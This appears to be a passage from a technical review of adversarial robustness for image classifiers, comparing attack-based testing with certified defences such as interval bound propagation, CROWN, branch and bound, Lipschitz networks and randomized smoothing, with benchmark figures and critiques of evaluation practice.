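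PAD resisted the attacks best. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to its large segmentation model, which makes useful gradients hard to obtain. They attribute DIFFender's relative resistance to the randomness of its diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. Both explanations sound a lot like gradient masking. Talluri reviews a related family of defences, which use diffusion models to clean whole images, and reports that their robustness collapsed once attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly. The adaptive tests therefore can't establish whether PAD is robust or whether a better attack would break it. The explanation for Zmask and Jedi is more convincing because both look for properties that seem to make a patch work, so an attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch.

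The benchmark included two certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. Against one single-patch attack, they scored 68.5 and 69.2 on a popular detector, while the empirical defences NutNet and PAD scored 87.4 and 86.6. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the empirical defences perform better. This is true of this test, but all four scores measure performance under one attack that wasn't tailored to the defences, and none is a certified score. An adaptive attack could lower NutNet's score by any amount, whereas the proofs behind the certified defences guarantee a minimum for part of their performance.

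### Auditing the cases that averages hide

Jung and Szyller address a different weakness of attack tests. A robust accuracy of 90% doesn't measure how easily the worst images fail. To look for such cases, they plant "canaries" in the training data, which are images with a deliberately wrong label, usually the class that another model ranks second. They choose images that already lie close to a boundary between classes, train the model with its usual defence, and check that it has learned the wrong label. They then search for a small change, within the budget, that brings back the original label.

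In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. An ordinary attack succeeded on 36.82% of the images the model had classified correctly. When 1% of the training images were turned into canaries, the search restored the original label on 91.10% of the canaries the model had learned. The model's ordinary robust accuracy hardly changed, so a standard test would have missed the difference.

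The two percentages measure different things. The auditors picked fragile images and trained the model on false labels for them. A picture of a dog labeled "cat" still looks like a dog, so it isn't surprising that a small perturbation brings back the answer "dog". The result shows that adversarial training can leave some training examples very poorly protected, but it doesn't lower the upper bound on robust accuracy for ordinary test images. Jung and Szyller are equally careful about certified models. A canary with a smaller certified radius than a normal image has a weaker guarantee, but only a successful attack inside that radius would break the guarantee.

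### The case for testing

Researchers still rely mostly on tests, because a test works on any model and on any threat that someone can simulate, including clothing patterns, odd shapes and printed patches. Certificates exist for far fewer combinations of model and threat. Those for object detectors, for instance, require the defender to set a limit on the number and size of the patches in advance. Zheng and colleagues report results for the two certified defences with only one or two patches, but they tested the other defences with three. Testing several kinds of budget can also expose a model that is robust to only one of them. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robust accuracy across different budgets on leading models.

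Attack tests also tend to give higher accuracy figures than certificates do. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, with an L-infinity budget, for a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images. Even far smaller networks are difficult to certify with a prover.

For many adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, later attacks have lowered the AutoAttack figure by a few hundredths of a percentage point (from 66.58% to 66.56% for one model) or not at all. These networks have no extra filtering step or random component that might hide the gradient, and many people have tried to break them, so their true robust accuracy may well be close to the published figure.

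Attack tests alone can't show how well a model will withstand attacks that weren't tried. Local Gradient Smoothing did well in tests until someone attacked it differently, and the earlier results gave no indication of how far its accuracy would fall. Tests also give higher numbers than certificates partly because a test gives an upper bound on accuracy under attack, while a certificate gives a lower bound. If the same model scores 75% in a test and 62% with a certificate, the extra 13 points are not evidence of additional robustness.

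Certified defences tend to be slower and reduce accuracy more than empirical ones, but the gap is shrinking. Salman and colleagues describe an early certified patch defence that cut ImageNet accuracy by about 30 points and took 149.5 seconds to classify 1,024 images, while an ordinary ResNet-50 took 0.67 seconds. Their fastest large transformer took 3.2 seconds. Empirical defences can be slow too, and PAD needs about 30 seconds for a single image. They can also reduce accuracy. Bunzel compared the ImageNet models on RobustBench with undefended networks of the same architecture and found the defended ones 8.5 points less accurate on clean images, on average. The masking defence by Xiang and colleagues lost less than one point, although it defends against patches and not against faint changes to the whole picture. Designing a good adaptive attack also takes skilled people a lot of time, and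 each new defence needs a new one.

### What each can support in a safety argument

A safety argument sets out the claims and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A successful attack can settle one of those claims by showing that the model is vulnerable. An unsuccessful attack shows only that particular testers, with a particular amount of access and effort, failed to fool the model on most of the test images. This evidence is useful if the expected attackers are no more capable than the testers, but it weakens as attacks improve, so the developer has to keep repeating the tests.

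A certificate supports a claim such as "no square patch covering up to 2% of the picture can make the model mislabel these images". The claim holds however skilled the attacker is, provided that the patch stays within the assumed size, the proof method is sound and the software has no serious bugs. To extend the claim to images the model will process in use, the developer also has to argue that the test images resemble them. Developers can support a certificate with attack tests, which can reveal mistakes on certified images and show what happens just outside the budget.

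Both percentages are averages over a test set, and an attacker doesn't have to pick images at random, so neither is the probability that the model will withstand an attack. In the example with 100 images, an attacker who can choose the scene will avoid the 62 certified images and target the other 38. The model already fails on 25 of those, and the remaining 13 are undecided. Anyone who uses the 62% figure in a safety argument therefore has to explain why the attacker can't choose the scene, or what will limit the harm when the model gets an uncertified image wrong.

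## Certificates computed by bounding the network's outputs

The most direct way to prove robustness is to calculate, from a network's weights, how far its class scores can move while the attacker stays within the budget. Software that does this is called a verifier. The margin is the correct label's score minus another label's score. If the margin over every other label stays above zero, no attack within the budget can change the predicted label.

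### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, each colour value *x* starts as the range from *x* − ε to *x* + ε. From these ranges, the verifier calculates a range for every value in the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the output scores.

Most layers are linear, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. *W* stands for the weights and *b* for the constants. If each input range has centre μ and radius *r*, the formulas given in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) for the output ranges are

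$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |*W*| is *W* with all minus signs removed. The second formula adds up the largest effect each input could have, as if all of them pushed the output in the same direction.

Between the linear layers there is usually a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. It never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier can apply it to the two ends of a range [*l*, *u*]:

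$$l' = \max(0, l), \qquad u' = \max(0, u).$$

For example, a network with inputs *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 0.5 might compute two label scores, *z*₁ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *z*₂ = *x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5. Without an attack, the scores are 1 and 0.5, so the network predicts the first label by a margin of 0.5.

| ε | Range of *z*₁ | Range of *z*₂ | IBP lower bound on margin | True minimum margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
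| 0.15 | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

With ε at 0.1, the lowest *z*₁ is still above the highest *z*₂, so IBP certifies the image. With ε at 0.15, the ranges overlap and certification fails, although no attack within that budget exists. The score *z*₁ falls to 0.7 only if *x*₁ is 0.35, and *z*₂ rises to 0.8 only if *x*₁ is 0.65, but *x*₁ can't have both values. IBP is sound because its lower bound is never above the true minimum, but it is incomplete. Here it stops certifying at an ε of 0.125, half the size of the smallest successful attack.

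### Linear relaxation

Subtracting the two formulas before calculating any ranges fixes this example. *x*₁ cancels, leaving a margin of 2*x*₂ − 0.5, and the minimum for an ε of 0.15 is exactly 0.2. Chiang and colleagues do the same with the last layer of their networks and report noticeably better results. The trick doesn't help with earlier layers, because there are ReLUs between them and the scores.

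CROWN, a method from 2018, also carries formulas through the ReLUs, by bounding each one between two straight lines. The verifier can then write a lower bound on the margin as a weighted sum of the inputs, in which shared terms cancel, and find its minimum directly.

If a ReLU's input *v* is always positive or always negative within the budget, the ReLU is already a straight line and the replacement is exact. A ReLU is unstable if the range [*l*, *u*] of its input includes both signs. The two lines are then

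$$\alpha v \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(v) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(v-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Suppose a value *v* inside a network can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the margin is 0.6 − ReLU(*v*) + ReLU(2*v* − 1). Its true minimum is 0.1, at *v* = 0.5. IBP finds that each ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and combines the worst cases, which gives a lower bound of −0.4. With the straight lines, and α set to ¼ for the second ReLU, the bound is

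$$0.6 - \frac{v+1}{2} + \frac{2v-1}{4} = -0.15.$$

This bound is tighter than IBP's but still too low for a certificate. It depends on α, and setting α to 0 gives −0.4 again. A later version, α-CROWN, uses gradients to search for the best slopes. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search can reduce the number of certificates but can't produce a false one.

### Branch and bound

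To close the remaining gap, a verifier can split the problem into cases. If *v* is at most 0, both ReLUs output zero and the margin is 0.6. If *v* is at least 0, the first ReLU outputs *v*, and setting α = ½ makes the bound 0.6 − *v* + (2*v* − 1)/2 = 0.1. The margin is positive in both cases, so the verifier can issue the certificate.

Branch and bound computes a bound on the margin, splits any case it can't settle, usually at an unstable ReLU, and repeats this on the new cases. Once it has fixed the sign of every unstable ReLU's input in a case, the network is linear within that case. The verifier can then either prove that the margin is positive or find an image for which it isn't, so the method is complete.

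But each split can double the number of cases, so 30 unstable ReLUs can produce more than a billion. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Verifiers therefore use a time limit and leave some images undecided. With 1,000 seconds per image, checking one group of CIFAR-10 networks took 1,585 hours. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 227 hours, and the same networks still came out best.

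### The 2026 verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers every year on hardware of equal cost. For each problem, a verifier has to prove a property of a network or find an input that violates it. Verifiers gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for an incorrect one.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines α-CROWN with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279 and PyRAT with 1,814. Two people at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

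The winner did less well on some of the image problems. Two of them use Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Images and networks | Problems | Proved | Attack found | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two ResNets | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet, one ResNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, two small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, six networks trained for certification | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
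| ImageNet, VGG16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These figures aren't certified accuracies, because the people who proposed the problems chose the images. For the first three rows, they removed images that CROWN alone could certify. SuperSimple, an entry that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved none of the CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet problems, although it also ran without a graphics processor. The VGG16 row shows that a verifier can handle a network with 138 million parameters on full-size photographs, but it covers only 18 problems, and in some of them the attacker may change only one pixel.

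ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while the winner managed 123. ACT's perfect score looks too good, and it is weak evidence because ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other problems. The benchmark's designers also warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers, because they had removed most images with a known attack.

Across the main track, the judges counted 94 incorrect answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, one from α,β-CROWN, and none from Vibecheck or PyRAT. Some of these errors are faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs. The organisers eventually want verifiers to output proofs that can be checked separately.

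### Certified training

Bounds on an ordinary network usually become too wide to be useful after a few layers. Certified training adjusts the weights to keep the bounds narrow. It minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, calculated from the verifier's lower bounds on the margins. Standard adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the worst image that an attack has found, and this loss may be lower than the true worst-case loss.

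The best methods still rely on IBP, even though it gives the loosest bounds described here. Training adapts the network to whichever bound it uses, so it matters less that IBP's bounds are loose on ordinary networks. Training is unstable at first, so researchers usually start with ε at zero and raise it gradually.

Pure IBP training greatly reduces clean accuracy, and two newer methods lose less of it by combining IBP with attacks. SABR runs an attack and then computes interval bounds only for a small box around the image it found. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the certified loss and the loss under attack. A training loss that mixes in attacks doesn't prove robustness, so a complete verifier has to check the trained network.

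The strongest CIFAR-10 results for L-infinity budgets come from networks that Ladner and colleagues describe as a source of hard competition problems. At ε = 2/255, a seven-layer network trained with MTL-IBP has 83.5% clean accuracy and 66.0% certified accuracy. At ε = 8/255, clean accuracy is 57.2% and certified accuracy is 35.5%. The best accuracy under attack on RobustBench at this larger budget is 73.7%, about twice the certified accuracy, but it comes from a much larger model.

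Certified accuracy at 8/255 has hardly improved in years. A 2021 version of plain IBP training reached 35.0%, and Kaulen and colleagues got 35.4% by tuning plain IBP more carefully. Newer methods have helped more with small budgets. On Tiny ImageNet at ε = 1/255, Kaulen and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy from 27.7% to 30.7%, with 39.8% clean accuracy.

Kaulen and colleagues also warn that published figures are too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their training settings by looking at test-set results. They did the same to keep their results comparable, but when they chose the settings on separate images instead, nearly all the results were worse. The certificates on the test images remain valid, but the percentages overstate how well the networks would do on new images.

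Verification time is also becoming a limit. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 test cases within 1,000 seconds each. For a wider version of the 2/255 network, 14.3% of the cases timed out. This network may be more robust than the narrower one, but the timeouts prevent anyone from proving it. Its certified accuracy is lower, at 60.3% compared with 66.0%, but its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the narrower network.

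### Lipschitz-constrained networks

Another approach is to build the network so that its scores can't change quickly. A function has Lipschitz constant *K* if its output never moves more than *K* times as far as its input. The certified radius then follows from the margin, which *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) defines as the top score minus the runner-up. If *m*(*x*) is this margin and distances are measured in L2, the label can't change within

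$$R = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,K}.$$

The √2 appears because moving the list of scores by a distance *d* can lower the top score and raise the runner-up by *d*/√2 each, which narrows the gap by √2*d*. The verifier runs the network once and divides, so a certificate takes almost no computation beyond the prediction itself.

Finding a good value for *K* is difficult. The product of all the layers' constants is always valid, but it can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together the two layers leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1.

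Orthogonal layers avoid this problem because they preserve all distances, like a rotation. The weights of the tiny network from the IBP example are an orthogonal matrix multiplied by √2, so *K* is √2. The margin of 0.5 therefore gives a certified radius of 0.25, which is exactly the distance to the nearest input with a different label.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) explain in *LipNeXt* that keeping the layers orthogonal during training used to require a lot of computation, and that most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters. Their training method moves directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. They also replaced convolutions with shifts of the image, after proving that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the edges preserves distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. This let them train ImageNet models with one to two billion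 parameters, and accuracy kept improving with size. At an L2 radius of 1, their certified accuracy on ImageNet was up to 8 points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks.

Hu and colleagues also report the best certified accuracy among Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. The previous generation of these networks was already strong. The table below lists the L2 results for BRONet, introduced in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), and the best results from certified training.

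| Network | Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| MTL-IBP | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| MTL-IBP | Tiny ImageNet | L-infinity, 1/255 | 39.8% | 30.7% |
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | L2, 72/255 | 81.6% | 57.2% |
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | L2, 108/255 | 81.6% | 42.5% |

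An L2 radius of 36/255 is a small budget. If the change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, each colour value moves by about 0.25% of its range. An L2 certificate would need a radius of about 111/255 to cover every L-infinity change of 2/255, and BRONet certifies only 42.5% of the images at a slightly smaller radius. An attack with L-infinity changes of 8/255 reduced BRONet's accuracy to 21.0%, which is below the 35.5% certified accuracy of the best network trained for that budget.

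More training data can raise the certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the field, adding images from a generative model has raised it by up to 8 points. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, each doubling of the training set added about 5 points.

### Interval bounds for patches

Chiang and colleagues adapted IBP to patches in 2020. For a fixed patch position, every colour value inside the patch gets the range from 0 to 1, and every value outside keeps its exact original value. The verifier sends these ranges through the network as usual. It then repeats the calculation for every position and takes the worst margin for each rival label *y*:

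$$\underline{m}_y = \min_{\ell \in L} \underline{m}_y(\ell).$$

Here *L* is the set of positions, and the underlined *m* is IBP's lower bound. A 5 by 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image has 784 positions, which a verifier can check for a finished network. Training takes much more computation, because it would need all 784 calculations for every image at every step. Chiang and colleagues estimated that training their largest network, a five-layer convolutional one, would take 15 days this way.

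They therefore trained on a random sample of positions. With 20 positions per image, training took 15.4 hours and produced their best result for this patch size, 30.3% certified and 47.8% clean accuracy. Sampling doesn't weaken the certificates, because the final check still covers every position, but it does make a network of a given size less robust. Small networks averaged 22.0% certified accuracy when trained on all positions and 18.6% when trained on ten random ones, though training on ten was more than 50 times faster. Using the saved time to train a larger network more than made up for the loss.

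Chiang and colleagues also trained a second network to predict the most damaging patch positions. This helped slightly on the small networks. On the large network, with 20 positions per image, it raised certified accuracy from 50.8% to 51.9% for 2 by 2 patches but lowered it from 30.3% to 29.6% for 5 by 5 patches.

The same approach works for scattered pixels with a change to the first layer. If the attacker can alter *k* inputs, the verifier adds up the *k* largest weights for each first-layer value, ignoring their signs, to find the most that value can change. With ten altered pixels, this certified 86.8% of MNIST images, against 29.2% for Levine and Feizi's 2019 defence. On CIFAR-10 the older defence certified more, 45.0% against 25.6%. IBP's figures come from a simple network in which every first-layer value depends on the whole image. Convolutional networks did worse, certifying 15.3%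 or less on CIFAR-10. The calculation treats each filter position separately, as if the attacker could alter ten pixels at every position at once.

The architecture of the large patch-certified network reaches about 89% clean accuracy with ordinary training, roughly 41 points more than with certified training. Chiang and colleagues doubted that the method would scale to ImageNet, where each of the 37,249 positions of a 32 by 32 patch requires a pass through a much larger network. The ranges are also a problem because a filter that lies entirely inside the patch could receive any input, and that uncertainty spreads to more of the network with every further layer.

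## Certificates from adding random noise

Randomized smoothing classifies an image by taking a vote among the labels that the network gives to many noisy copies of it. The proof concerns this vote and requires no analysis of the network, so it works for a network of any size or design. Randomized smoothing can therefore certify large ImageNet models, most of which verifiers cannot handle.

### The vote and its guarantee

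To smooth a classifier's answer on the dog photograph, the defender adds an independent random number to each of the 150,528 colour values. The numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. An ordinary classifier *f*, the base classifier, then labels the noisy copy. The smoothed classifier *g* returns the label that *f* is most likely to give to such copies:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

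A small attack moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most copies of the attacked photograph could equally well have come from the original. The vote therefore can't change much. Two groups had already proved guarantees of this kind when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote can justify. If the winning label has a probability of at least *p*_A and every other label has at most *p*_B, no attack with an L2 size below

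$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the winner. Most researchers simply set *p*_B to 1 − *p*_A, which gives the shorter formula quoted earlier, *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). With σ at 0.5 and *p*_A at least 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. The short formula gives no certificate when the winner has less than half the vote. If "dog" gets 45% and no other label gets more than 10%, the full formula still gives a radius of 0.29.

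The proof looks for the worst base classifier that fits what the defender knows. Suppose *f* labels 99% of the noisy copies "dog", and an attacker shifts the photograph by δ. The other 1% of copies do the most damage if they all lie on the side towards which the attacker is moving. In the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to δ separates "dog" from everything else. The shift brings the cloud ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations closer to that boundary, and the share of "dog" falls to

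$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, shows that no other arrangement is worse. In the example, an attack of size 0.5 leaves "dog" with at least 91% of the vote, and an attack of size 1 leaves it with at least 63%. An attack of size 1.16 can reduce the share to 50%, where the guarantee ends.

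A base classifier with this flat boundary could exist, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. Real networks rarely have such an unfavourable boundary, so their true radius may be larger. Similar reasoning works for other kinds of randomness, such as hiding random pixels, but leads to different formulas.

### Estimating the vote from samples

No one can calculate *p*_A exactly for a large network, so the defender estimates it. In the standard procedure, the defender uses 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the winning label, then draws 100,000 fresh copies and counts how many get that label. From this count, the defender calculates a lower confidence bound that has at most a 0.001 probability of exceeding the true *p*_A. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the label and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

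If the model labels 99,100 of the 100,000 copies "dog", the lower bound is about 0.990 and the radius is 1.16. With 991 of 1,000 copies, the bound would be just under 0.98 and the radius about 1.0.

Even a unanimous vote gives a limited radius, because after *n* votes for the same label, the best lower bound on that label's probability is 0.001 to the power 1/*n*.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest radius | With σ = 0.5 |
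|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20 σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 σ | 2.17 |

A base classifier that labels every image "dog" has an infinite true radius, but a finite number of samples can certify only a finite radius. Ten times as many samples add only about half a σ to the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, and *RRISE* puts the time for all 50,000 validation images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

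The failure probability of 0.001 comes from the randomness of the noise drawn during certification. If a researcher certifies 1,000 images, the expected number of false certificates is at most one. The probability describes the procedure, not the chance that a particular finished certificate is wrong.

The model also has to sample noisy copies of the image when it is in use, but usually far fewer than for certification. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet model took 0.15 seconds per prediction. The model abstains unless one label has a clear lead, to avoid returning a label that leads by chance. At σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of unattacked images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

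An attacker can make abstention much more common. An attack of size 1.1 on the dog photograph, though inside the certified radius of 1.16, could reduce the share of "dog" to 55%. 100 votes are rarely enough to confirm so small a lead, so the model would usually return no label. Near the edge of the radius, the deployed model therefore provides something closer to certified detection than to certified recovery. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius, within which the winner keeps a clear lead.

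### Criticism of the estimates

The usual Clopper-Pearson confidence interval is wider than necessary. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, shows that the excess width is greatest when *p*_A is close to 1, which gives the largest radii. Randomizing the interval brings its failure probability to exactly 0.001 and makes it as short as a valid interval can be.

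Voráček also objects to fixing the number of samples in advance. Ten copies may be enough to see that an image can't be certified, in which case the other 99,990 are wasted. If 100,000 copies turn out to be too few, the researcher can't simply draw more and test again, because the first test has used up the permitted failure probability. Voráček instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that all hold at once, however long sampling continues. In one version, the researcher updates the interval each time the number of samples doubles, and allots a smaller part of the 0.001 failure probability to each update. They can stop as soon as the answer is clear.

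A more fundamental problem is that computers round numbers. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a classifier that takes a single number, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and answers 1 if the result exactly equals the original number. The answer is always 1 in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it was 1 for every noisy copy of 210/255 and only 46% of noisy copies of 0. The smoothed classifier therefore gives 0 and 210/255 different labels, although they are only about 0.82 apart and the standard procedure had certified a radius of 1.26 around one of them.

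Voráček and Hein extended the trick to images. They proved that a classifier can get 100% certified accuracy at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest developer could use this to fake certificates on a known test set. Their corrected procedure takes almost no extra computation for ordinary images. It gave nearly the same results as the original on the real classifiers they tested, so rounding probably hasn't distorted published figures much.

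Researchers often summarise a smoothed model by its average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. A model that labels every picture "dog" is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10, and its radius on those images grows without limit as the noise level σ increases. The researchers also reached the best average on CIFAR-10 with training strategies that included discarding hard images. Certified accuracy at a stated radius is harder to inflate this way.

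### The cost of noise and the limits for L-infinity

A larger σ allows a larger certified radius but makes the images harder to recognise. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same noise. On ImageNet, the smoothed models had a clean accuracy of 67% with σ at 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. The model with σ at 0.25 certified 49% of the images at radius 0.5, and the model with σ at 1.0 certified 12% at radius 3.

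Smoothing is much less useful against L-infinity attacks. A change of up to ε in each of *d* colour values can have L2 size ε√*d*, so the certified L-infinity radius is the L2 radius divided by √*d*, as *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes. For the dog photograph, √*d* is 388, so an L2 radius of 1.16 covers L-infinity changes of only 0.003, less than one step on the 256-level brightness scale. Covering changes of 8/255 would take an L2 radius of 12.2. To certify that radius, even with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be at least 3.2, over three times the full range of a colour value.

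A different kind of noise wouldn't help much. Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) that any noise giving an L-infinity guarantee for every base classifier must have a standard deviation that grows with √*d* at nearly all pixels. Kumar, Levine and colleagues found in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) that normal noise is within a constant factor of the best noise in a broader family of similar distributions. A defender could escape some of these limits by measuring more than the winning class's share of the votes. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) describes one such algorithm, which gives larger radii but is 100 times slower.

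Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and averaging them removes much of the noise. Averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter. Consistent with this, at an L2 radius of 1 they certified 37% of ImageNet images but only 22% of the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, although ImageNet has 100 times as many classes. However, they used different base networks for the two datasets.

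### Removing the noise before classification

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so the defender can put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treat the pair as *f*. The first version of this idea, in 2020, certified 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, well below Cohen and colleagues' 49%, because its denoisers were not good enough.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model, trained to generate images by removing this kind of noise. They found the stage of the diffusion process whose noise level matched σ, removed all the noise in one step, and passed the result to a standard classifier. Image generators normally take hundreds of small steps, but a single step was faster and more accurate for this task, probably because each further step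 adds new noise and replaces more of the original image with generated detail. Without retraining either model, they certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points more than any earlier method.

The denoiser makes more mistakes at larger radii. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues point out that the denoised picture equals the original plus a multiple of the denoiser's error in estimating the noise. The classifier therefore receives pictures unlike those it was trained on. Carlini and colleagues had already tried training the classifier further on denoised pictures. Hedayatnia and colleagues instead searched for noise that made the denoised picture especially confusing to the classifier, and trained it on those pictures.

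| Method | ImageNet test images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, random noise in training | 100 | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, worst-case noise in training | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

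The last two rows use only 100 test images, so their standard errors are about four to five points. The 74% is not clearly better than Carlini and colleagues' 71.1%, though Hedayatnia and colleagues used a much smaller classifier. The gain at radius 3 is more convincing. Each row also combines results from models with different noise levels, so no single model achieves all the figures in a row.

### Choosing the noise for each image

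The theorem requires the same σ for the original and the attacked image. Some images tolerate more noise than others, but choosing σ separately for each one could violate this requirement, because an attacker might change the choice of σ as well as the vote.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) solve this by also certifying the choice of σ. One smoothed network selects σ from a short list, and its certificate gives a radius within which the selection can't change. A second smoothed classifier labels the image using the selected σ and gets its own radius. The smaller radius is valid for the whole system. Each certificate may fail with probability 0.0005, so the total failure probability remains 0.001. Sun et al. also formalised the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

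Their main comparison is with Multiscale, an earlier method that always uses the largest σ that gives a certificate. These are the ImageNet results:

| Noise | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
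| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The paper reports relative gains over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at the three middle radii, which are 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. Fixed noise with σ at 0.5 does better than the dual method at every radius up to 1.5, even without the dual method's extra training. It fails at radius 2 because 10,000 samples can't certify a radius above 1.6 at that noise level. The dual method is useful to a defender who wants one model for both small and large radii, but it takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

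### Discarding noisy copies

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual formula can give false certificates if noisy copies that look implausible, or that the classifier is unsure about, are discarded and only the rest are counted as votes. If the filter discards nine copies in ten and "dog" gets 90% of the remaining votes, only 9% of all the copies were both kept and labelled "dog", and the theorem applies to that 9%. An attack can also change how many copies the filter keeps, which the 90% doesn't measure.

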